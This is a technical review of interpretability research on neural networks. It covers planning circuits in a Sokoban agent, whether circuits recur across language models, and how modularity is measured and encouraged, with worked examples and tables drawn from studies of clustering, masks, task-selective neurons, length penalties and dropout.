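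Researchers have described the planning process in more detail for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these studies is a recurrent network, which passes its activity through the same layers several times before each move. It learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in search procedure or model of the rules.

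*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict, for every square of the level, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these predictions form a route. As the network's activity passed through the layers, the route extended forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent dropped sections that would not work. When the experimenters added activity representing another route, the agent tended to follow that route. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra passes before its first move.

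In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of this process to the weights. Some groups of neurons each represent movement in one direction at every square. Sets of weights lengthen a route by copying this activity to the next square along, and when two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity is kept. These are elements of a two-way search, but the network plans for each box separately and keeps a different version of the plan in each layer. The researchers describe their account as partial.

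### Do the same circuits recur?

Each of these findings concerns one network or a few, so their wider value depends on whether similar circuits form in other networks. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the idea that they do the universality hypothesis, and write that efforts to understand large language models would be practically doomed without it. That goes too far, since better tools could make it feasible to analyse each network separately, but without some universality, findings about the IOI circuit would apply only to GPT-2 small.

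Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several image classifiers with different designs, which was early evidence that different networks learn similar features. For language models, the broadest test is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). It tracked circuits for four simple tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI) and comparing years, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The abilities and the types of attention head behind them appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and a circuit's size could vary considerably during training even when its algorithm did not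 change.

Wang and colleagues had been less sure that their circuit would appear in other models. They briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these did not attend to either name. In 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick examined the same model more closely and found that the IOI circuit did largely reappear. About 78 per cent of the circuit's heads also belonged to the circuit for naming the colour of an object from a list.

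The evidence on arithmetic is similar. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three of their models, though they worked out the later steps mainly in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues compared checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest at which it could do arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons present at each checkpoint rose steadily. On average across checkpoints, neurons that were also in the final set accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing the heuristics that applied to a problem also reduced accuracy at every checkpoint. This is evidence against the model having used a different mechanism earlier in that period, though the checkpoints do not cover the first 23,000 steps.

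In the induction circuits that Xu followed, the mechanism also lasted while the heads changed. Most of the evidence on recurrence comes from transformers trained on similar text and tested on a few simple tasks, so it offers little guidance on whether a circuit such as Claude's rhyme planning recurs in models from other developers.

### Which behaviours researchers choose

Tests of recurrence are biased by the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues picked IOI partly because it has an interpretable algorithm, which they could write down in three steps before looking for it in the model. Their work then gave later researchers a reason to choose IOI again. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates are easy to vary and there are earlier findings for comparison. Goodfire also chose a task with a known circuit, the years task.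 Researchers have therefore given a large share of their attention to a few behaviours for which they had reason to expect a tidy answer.

After choosing a task, researchers also choose which examples of it to study. Both teams that studied arithmetic in open models used only numbers that fit in one token and traced the mechanism on problems the models got right. Jenner and colleagues kept only chess puzzles with a single best line. These restrictions reduce noise, but they also remove the cases where a mechanism is most likely to be messy or to fail. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that they could miss some types of heuristic because they defined the types by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

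To estimate more fairly how much of a network consists of understandable circuits, researchers would need to choose behaviours at random and report failures alongside successes. Anthropic's figure of about a quarter is useful because it counts failures. But its researchers chose the prompts and judged which graphs were satisfying, so the rate for randomly chosen text could be quite different.

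## Measuring whether trained networks are modular

Tracing a circuit explains one behaviour at a time, while measures of modularity cover a whole network or compare many tasks. Some measures divide the network into groups using only its weights. Others start from a list of tasks and look for the weights or neurons that each task needs.

### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the weights between neighbouring layers as lines. The strength of each line is the absolute value of its weight. They then looked for groups of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network.

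They measured the quality of a division into k groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of the lines leaving the group ÷ total strength of the lines at each of its neurons)

The denominator counts each line inside the group twice, once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of connection strength that crosses from one group to another, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

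Suppose neurons A and B in one layer connect to C and D in the next. The table gives the best possible division into two groups for two arrangements of the same four weights:

| Arrangement | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | Lowest n-cut | Share crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 10% |
| Shuffled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 53% |

In the original, A and C form one group and B and D the other. In the shuffled version, A has both strong connections, so every division is poor. This comparison is needed because any network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with at least 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Finding the best division of a large network takes too much computation, so they used an approximate method, spectral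 clustering, usually with 12 groups.

Their main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers, which learned to classify handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing. In one set of runs, the researchers removed 90 per cent of the weights in the last part of training, a procedure called pruning, and divided each network into ten groups. The share of connection strength that crossed between groups was:

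| Task | Dropout in training | Trained networks | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | no | 71% | 74% |
| Digits | yes | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing | no | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing | yes | 65% | 73% |

Each row averages ten networks, and 39 of the 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 of their own shuffled copies. Chance can't explain this, but the difference is small, and about two-thirds of the connection strength still crosses between groups. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". That paper divided each network into four groups, and its results depended on the data. Every network that classified clothing had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, as did about two-thirds of those that classified digits but only one in ten of those that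 classified colour photographs.

Pruning and dropout account for some of the effect. In one experiment, only two of ten smaller digit networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies before pruning. All six of the large image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture.

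They also tested whether the measure responds to a task that people would divide in two. Each image showed two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other they were different and the network had to add them and give only the last digit of the sum. A network that adds could process each half of the image separately and combine the results at the end. The adding networks differed more from their shuffled copies than the naming networks did, but their n-cuts were no lower. The measure therefore detects some division of labour, but only weakly.

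A low n-cut can also be misleading. Networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, which works much like weight decay, sometimes had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from everything else. The researchers discarded those networks and trained new ones. Weight size is an imperfect guide to how much two neurons interact. If the weights into a ReLU neuron become ten times larger and those out of it ten times smaller, the network computes the same outputs, but its graph changes.

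The n-cut uses no data or activations, so a cluster need not do any recognisable job. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports a test of whether clusters are more important and coherent than random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group was important if the network's performance depended on it, and coherent if its neurons responded consistently to the same features of the input. Some clusters were both important and coherent, but others were not. All this work used image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about language models.

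### Masks that isolate a task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead. They trained a network, froze its weights and then trained a mask, a list of choices about which weights to keep, on just one part of the original task. Each weight has an adjustable number l, and the mask keeps the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^−l). This probability starts at 0.9. Training the mask minimises

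task loss + α × (sum of l over all weights)

The second term pushes every l down at the same constant rate, so a weight survives only if the task loss pushes its l up. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half and sets the others to zero. The researchers allowed only these two choices because a mask that could also rescale weights might create a function the network had never learned.

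They looked for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if it applies the same weights whenever it needs the same function. Someone writing a program by hand would normally aim for both.

One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which encourages the network to share weights between them. The masks that selected the weights for each operation still differed, especially in the hidden layers. When a feedforward network had only its addition weights and the input specified multiplication, it tended to add. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

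The amount of overlap is hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition needed 100 weights and multiplication needed the same 100 plus 280 others, the overlap divided by the combined total would be 26 per cent, even though addition would have no weights of its own. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they remove the weights in a mask.

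The test of reuse was to compute a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adding mechanism would be enough for both. These were the results for a mask trained on a + b:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask, feedforward network | 20% | 94% |
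| All except those in the mask, LSTM | 2% | 100% |

Guessing among 100 answers would give an accuracy of 1 per cent. The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Even when the networks handled one sum at a time, so that the two sums would not compete for the same neurons, they did not learn to use the same weights for both.

This seems to contradict the result of the routing task of Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, in which a shared hidden pathway beat separate ones. But in that task, the experimenters set the gates that directed each input through the hidden layer, and each source trained with several destinations. In double addition, the network has to learn the routing itself, and only two routes could share a pathway, so sharing offers a much smaller advantage in speed. Csordás and colleagues suggest that learning the routing is the obstacle, because an ordinary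 network uses the same weights to move information and to transform it, and training has difficulty putting two sources into a common format.

A further experiment supports this explanation less directly. Researchers trained a network to classify digits several times, scrambling the pixels in a different order each time. They added a new first layer for each order, which could undo the scrambling so that the later layers could be reused. Training mostly used new weights instead, and shared old ones only when free weights began to run out. The later layers shared much more when the researchers initialized the masks to strongly favor weights already in use.

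Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks learn general rules for combining instructions. They trained networks on all kinds of command from SCAN, a dataset in which commands such as "jump twice" are translated into "JUMP JUMP". They then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Other verbs still appeared with words such as "twice", so the mask should have kept any general rule for repeating an action. But with the mask applied, the networks did much worse on the missing combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the final layer's weights for the output "JUMP". The researchers conclude that the networks recognised particular patterns of words instead of applying rules. They found similar results on school-style mathematics problems, with masks trained on easy examples and tested on hard ones.

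That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't fully support it. The penalty removes every weight that isn't needed for the chosen examples, and some of those weights may make a general rule reliable on harder inputs. Training a mask also finds a set of weights that is sufficient for the task, which may not be the set the full network normally uses. Removing those weights and checking what the network can no longer do, as in the double-addition test, is therefore better evidence than the mask alone. Results from subnetworks may also depend on the task, since *Break It Down* (2023), according to its subtitle, found evidence for "structural compositionality" in neural networks.

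Even image classifiers, which people usually expect to share most of their features across classes, had weights that mattered for only one class. When Csordás and colleagues trained a mask without images of one class, accuracy dropped sharply on that class and barely changed on the others. They had left the final layer unmasked, so the drop came from the layers that detect features. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background.

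### Selective neurons

Neuroscientists have long studied specialisation in brains by recording which neurons are active during a task and by observing which abilities people lose after brain damage. Researchers can use both methods on an artificial network, and can choose exactly which parts to damage. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks, and some groups of neurons became active during only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained vision networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks divided into two distinct subnetworks, one for faces and one for objects.

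The designers had not built these divisions into the architecture. In the small network of Jarvis and colleagues, by contrast, no neuron was specific to a single context, so training on several tasks does not always produce such divisions. Experimenters can also show that a neuron is selective only among the tasks they included. A neuron that responds to faces and not to objects could still respond to animals or handwriting. A neuron can also be active during a task without affecting the answer.

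Researchers studying language models have first asked whether language is separate from reasoning. In people, these abilities depend largely on different brain networks, and brain damage can leave someone with severe language problems but intact formal reasoning. According to Han and colleagues, in 2025 AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a brain-scanning method to find neurons selective for language by comparing a model's activity on two kinds of input, and showed that language tasks depend on those neurons. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. In 2026, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits for formal linguistic tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They found some separation, but Han and colleagues point out that the functional category combines abilities that depend on several networks in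 the human brain.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues tested for finer divisions. They collected 46 tasks in four domains, each corresponding to a network in the human brain. The language tasks included subject-verb agreement, and the formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. The physical reasoning tasks included predicting whether an object floats or sinks, and the social reasoning tasks included inferring how someone feels after winning a competition. They tested six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights.

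Every example came in two versions with different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each task, the researchers scored every MLP neuron by attribution, summed the scores over all the examples and kept the top 0.1 per cent, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each list had 1,311 neurons, these averages would correspond to about 300 and 76 shared neurons. Two random lists of that length would share only one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore shared far fewer neurons than tasks in the same domain, but far more than chance would produce.

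In all six models, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Han and colleagues then checked these lists with ablations. While the model did one task, they overwrote the top neurons for a different task with the activity those neurons would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

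| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

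The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Language was the most clearly separate domain, since ablating its neurons hardly affected the others.

The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers, although language also had many in early layers. The separation is therefore between neurons in the same layers, and comparing layers alone would miss most of it.

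In one example, the researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they switched off its language neurons, its physical reasoning was right but its grammar was faulty. It wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when they switched off its physical-reasoning neurons instead. They switched off the top 5 per cent of neurons, 50 times as many as in the main analysis, so that the effects would show up in a single answer.

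### Similar wording or shared computation?

Tasks in one domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so neurons that only represent the topic could produce the same four groups. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks according to the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons:

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
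|---|---|
| Overlap of top neurons | 0.78 |
| Meaning of whole sentences | 0.39 |
| Average meaning of the words | 0.36 |
| Vocabulary | 0.12 |
| One of the models' own input vectors | 0.04 |

They also checked whether being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with every similarity measure, although the effect was weakest with the measure of sentence meaning (0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others). Topic therefore seems to explain part of the pattern but not all.

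Prompt format could explain some of the rest. Seven of the nine physical tasks shared a template with two worked examples followed by a new case, and three social tasks used a similar design. These similarities may have increased the overlap within physical reasoning and between physical and social reasoning. A stricter test would present the same problem in several formats, as the study did for arithmetic, with some sums written in digits and others in words.

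The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. If the four groups came only from the prompts, they should appear in this model too. Overlap was still 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but mostly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the divisions among kinds of reasoning depend on a model's ability to do the tasks.

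GPT-2 is a weak control, however. It usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so there was little difference in its preferences for attribution to trace. It is also so small that 0.1 per cent of its MLP neurons is only about 37, which makes overlaps noisy. A better control would be a larger model that understands the prompts but cannot yet solve the problems, such as an early checkpoint of one of the six models.

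The term "language neurons" may also leave out some neurons that process language, because attribution, like patching, misses any part of the network that does the same thing on both versions of a problem. When a model reads "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", or two physical problems with the same grammar, most of its processing of the sentence structure may be identical. The neurons responsible would then not appear among the top neurons for reasoning, even if the model couldn't reason without them. The result shows that the neurons that select a verb form are mostly different from those that select a sum, but reasoning may still depend on language processing.

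It also does not establish that each domain has its own module, because Han and colleagues did not measure how much the groups of neurons influence one another. They suggest measuring this in future work, for example to find out how language processing feeds into reasoning. They also acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested on human brains, so some of the assignments to brain networks are hypotheses.

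### Stable components and specific neurons

Li and Subramani's six-task comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because their circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were stable but not specific, and the reverse was true of their circuits of single neurons.

Their main results came from an attribution method that averages the gradient over several inputs between the original and the altered one. A second method, relevance patching, changes how the gradient passes through each layer. In this comparison, the specificity gap is the extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed instead of another task's:

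| Measure | First method | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring share, heads and blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Specificity gap, heads and blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Recurring share, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The contrast between coarse and fine units also held when the researchers replaced activity with an average instead of zero. The 5.4-point gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models, it was close to zero.

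The methods agreed much less about which parts belong to a circuit. Their scores for heads and blocks had a rank correlation of only 0.36, and the neuron circuits they found for the same task had an overlap of 0.16. This is a problem for any study that compares lists of important neurons, including the one by Han and colleagues, who used only one, simpler attribution method. Their ablations confirm that the listed neurons matter, but another method might have found other neurons that also matter.

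Recurrence across examples can also be a poor sign of importance. When the task was to choose between two names, ablating the common neuron circuit did not affect accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma-2-2B using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Every answer stayed correct when they removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, but removing each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features represented the sentence template, while different features selected the name in each example.

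Sparse autoencoders did not provide units that were both stable and specific. On average, 17 per cent of an example's feature circuit recurred, compared with 9 per cent of its neuron circuit in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. Feature and neuron circuits were about equally specific, but feature circuits needed only a tenth as many units.

The components that served every task seem to have general roles. Of the three attention heads common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, one was an attention sink, and the other two attended to the relevant words in every task. In a separate model, OLMo-2-1B, the share of its circuits that recurred peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined, so longer training did not make a task's circuit more uniform.

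### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in several ways that affect the answer:

| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Units | MLP neurons | Heads and whole MLP blocks, or MLP neurons |
| Selection | Top 0.1% after adding up all examples | Top 10% in each example, then those in at least half of examples |
| Ablation | Activity from the other version of the problem | Zero, checked with averages |
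| Comparison | Other tasks in the same domain and in other domains | The same task and the five others |
| Tasks | 46 in four domains | 6 |
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion weights | About 2.6 to 4 billion weights |

The size of the units being compared matters most. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models Han and colleagues used, has 80 MLP blocks with 28,672 neurons each. The top 0.1 per cent of its neurons is about 2,300, or 29 per block if they are evenly spread. Two tasks could each use a different 29 neurons in every block, so that they shared every block but no neurons. Removing the blocks would then ruin both tasks. Li and Subramani found that whole components were not specific to tasks, but the neurons inside them could still be strongly specialised, and both studies did find specialisation at the level of neurons.

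They also agree that specialisation weakens as researchers include more neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5 per cent of neurons instead of the top 0.1 per cent, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating this larger set lowered scores by 43 points within a domain and 17 points in other domains. The most important neurons are fairly specific, but many tasks share a much larger set of less important ones. The model therefore looks much more modular at a threshold of 0.1 per cent than at 5 per cent, and nothing in the model determines which threshold is right.

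This helps to explain why removing neuron circuits from the smaller models did more damage to other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the common neuron circuits contained just under 1 per cent of the model's MLP neurons on average, about ten times the share that Han and colleagues ablated. Addition and the three multiple-choice tasks lost between 26 and 31 per cent of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed. Setting activity to zero may have added to the damage, and a smaller model may have less room for each task to have separate neurons.

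The results on stability appear to conflict because the methods combine examples differently. Suppose one neuron has an attribution of 1 in a tenth of a task's examples and 0 in the rest, while another has an attribution of 0.05 in all of them. The method of Han and colleagues would rank the first neuron higher because its total is larger, but a circuit limited to neurons that are important in half of the examples would exclude it. A list of top neurons can therefore describe a task well overall even if most individual examples use only a small part of it. Han and colleagues do not report how much of each list recurs from one example to the next, so their result does not conflict with the figure of 4 per cent.

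The type of ablation mainly affects the size of the loss. Replacing neurons' activity with their activity on the other version of a problem gives the model false information, whereas replacing it with zeros or averages only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the formal reasoning neurons lowered performance in that domain by 33 points when using activity from the other version, 8 with averages and 6 with zeros. The separation between domains appears under all three methods, with losses in other domains always below 3 points, but the large losses in the main results partly reflect how strongly the intervention pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

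Li and Subramani could hardly have found broad domains because they tested only six tasks. The only two neuron circuits that overlapped noticeably were for the easy and hard versions of the same science test, as we would expect if circuits were divided by domain. Li and Subramani also note that larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific. Applying their example-by-example test to the models of Han and colleagues would show whether scale makes that difference.

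## What makes a network divide into specialised parts

The large language models in the 46-task study used largely separate neurons for grammar and arithmetic without being designed to. The small networks that computed two sums side by side learned addition twice, although learning it once would have been enough. Experimenters have varied the wiring, the tasks, the penalties on weights and the rules for which neurons may be active to find out what causes such divisions.

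### Separate wiring without separate jobs

The most direct way to make a network specialise is to wire its parts separately. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested whether that is enough. They built a recurrent network from two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module was fully connected internally, and they controlled the number of connections between the two. Each module saw a picture of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits, and which one depended on whether the two were both odd, both even or one of each. A module could do its part of the task by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit, for odd or even.

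Béna and Goodman distinguish structural modularity, which concerns how much denser the connections are within groups than between them, from functional modularity, which concerns whether the groups do different jobs. A standard measure of structural modularity is called Q. For two equal modules it is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

where p is the share of possible connections between the modules that exist. With 25 neurons per module, this gives:

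| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 (all) | 1 | 0 |
| 62 | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

They measured functional modularity by reading each digit from each module's activity, by silencing modules, and by correlating a module's activity across inputs that shared one digit. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. This may be because 62 connections still run in each direction at a Q of 0.41, as the table shows, which is far more than a module needs to send one bit.

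Specialisation also depended on the data. It disappeared when the experimenters made the two digits match more often, so that one could be predicted from the other, and it was stronger when the modules saw letters from two separate sets. Limited resources also encouraged specialisation. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised once they were too small to recognise two digits each. Accuracy fell as the number of connections decreased.

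Specialisation also changed while the network was running. In densely connected modules, it collapsed as soon as they exchanged information. If a module's own digit had not appeared yet, it began to specialise in the other digit. A researcher who measures a part at one moment could therefore misjudge what it does at another.

These were small networks on an artificial task, but a mathematical analysis of linear networks led to a similar conclusion. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023) examines how linear modules learn and finds that a modular architecture does not guarantee that its modules will specialise.

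### Tasks made of parts

Experiments with simulated evolution suggest one way that tasks could produce modules. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated logic circuits under "modularly varying goals", which kept changing but always combined the same sub-problems. For example, one goal was to output 1 if the inputs in both of two pairs differed, and another was to output 1 if the inputs in either pair differed. A circuit with a separate part for each pair adapts quickly because it only has to change how it combines their results. Circuits that evolved under changing goals became modular, while those that evolved under a fixed goal usually did not. However, evolution selects among random changes, so the result may not carry over to gradient descent.

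*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell et al., 2024) studies networks in which activity can't be negative and uses energy. It works out when such a network saves energy by giving each variable its own neurons.

A small example shows the idea. Suppose two neurons must represent quantities x and y, which each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. Energy is the average squared activity. In a separate code, the neurons represent x and y. In a mixed code, they represent (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, which carry the same information and vary by the same total amount. In both codes, each neuron also needs a constant large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. The codes therefore differ only in the energy that these constants use:

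| Combinations of x and y that occur | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| All, including both at an extreme | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Only those where the sizes of x and y add up to 1 or less | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The separate code is more efficient if both quantities can be extreme at once; otherwise, the mixed code is. The quantities may be uncorrelated in either case. Dorrell and colleagues' general condition likewise depends on which combinations of values occur, not on whether the variables are statistically independent.

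### Making long connections expensive

Neurons in an ordinary layer have no location. If two of them swap places and keep all their connections, neither the network's output nor its weight decay changes. Training therefore has no reason to keep strongly connected neurons close together, as brains do to save wiring. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave every neuron a position and made long connections more expensive. Leaving out a similar term for biases, their method minimises

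prediction loss + λ × (sum over all connections of length × absolute weight)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Gradient descent can get stuck with this penalty, so the method also swaps neurons. Suppose neurons A and B are on the left and right of one layer, and C and D are on the left and right of the next. A straight connection has length 1 and a diagonal one has length 3. The diagonal connections, A to D and B to C, have weights of 0.9 and the straight ones have weights of 0.1, so the total penalty is 5.6. Swapping the positions of C and D makes the strong connections straight and lowers the penalty to 2.4, without changing the output. Gradient descent could reduce the penalty as much only by weakening connections that the network needs.

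One test network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs. It divided into two parallel modules, one for each formula. This division required the length penalty and the swaps, but the researchers did not have to specify the modules in advance.

A network trained on addition modulo 59 developed three visible groups. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to majority voting, but removing one of three reliable voters would not change the result of a vote. The groups seem more like the frequencies in other addition networks, whose scores give a clear answer only when added together. A network can therefore have modules that are easy to see but can't do the task on their own.

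The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, and accuracy on three other classification tasks stayed at 100 per cent. On three sets of formulas, the error rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 11, although it was small to begin with. Every experiment ran on a laptop processor in two hours or less, so these results are weak evidence of how the penalty would affect large models.

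### Removing weak connections

A penalty can also encourage specialisation without giving neurons positions. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, while an L2 penalty adds up their squares, which has much the same effect as weight decay. Suppose that one weight would settle at 1 without a penalty and another at 0.1, and that the prediction loss for each is half the squared distance from that value. With a penalty of 0.5 times the absolute weight, or 0.25 times its square, they settle at:

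| Value without a penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.067 |

L1 regularisation reduces the size of every weight by the same fixed amount at each step, which removes connections that reduce the loss too little to offset the penalty, whereas L2 shrinks each weight in proportion to its size and so leaves weak connections in place.

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested how penalties on weights affect specialisation. They trained networks with three hidden layers to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of seven-bit inputs. They then removed one weight at a time, measured how much each answer changed, and scored how far the important weights concentrated their effects on single functions. After 5,000 passes through the training data, the median score in the deepest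 block of hidden weights was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with a weak L1 penalty and 0.88 with an L1 penalty five times as strong. The first block remained largely shared across functions. An L2 penalty at the higher strength produced less specialisation in the deeper blocks than the L1 penalty did.

They also tested whether the selected weights could perform their function on their own. With a strong L1 penalty, a small set of weights for one function retained most of the network's accuracy on that function and did worse on others. The researchers could also chain the weights for addition and multiplication to compute a(a + b) without retraining. At the two highest penalty strengths in this test, the chain did at least as well as the full network, although the researchers had to convert the intermediate result into clean bits between steps. Chaining also worked without the penalty, but needed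 far more weights.

Giving one function more weight in the loss did not reliably isolate it. When ab or a(a + b) counted five times as much, accuracy rose on all five functions. Emphasising a² or b² raised accuracy on that function but lowered average accuracy on the others. Emphasising a + b reduced accuracy even on a + b.

This experiment's design made late specialisation easier because each function had its own output neurons, so weights near the end of the network could specialise by serving different outputs. A language model lacks this separation because it uses the same outputs for all its tasks.

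Dropout may affect modularity more than the choice of weight penalty does. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other kinds of regularisation had more modest effects. They also found that grouping neurons by how they relate to the input gave quite different clusters from grouping them by how they relate to the output, so the way a network divides can depend on which relation a researcher measures.

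### Branches and experts

AlexNet, the image classifier from 2012, had two branches in its early layers because its developers needed to train it on two processors. The branches could not exchange information until after the second layer. One branch developed detectors for black-and-white edges and the other for broad patches of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, use other networks with branched early layers, or train on a different set of natural photographs.

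One proposed explanation for why a network divides into specialised parts is a feedback loop. If the first layer of a branch happens to contain a few extra colour detectors, its second layer can build better colour features. Those features make the colour detectors in the first layer more useful. Gradient descent has the same feedback property, since each part of a pathway grows faster when the rest of the pathway works.

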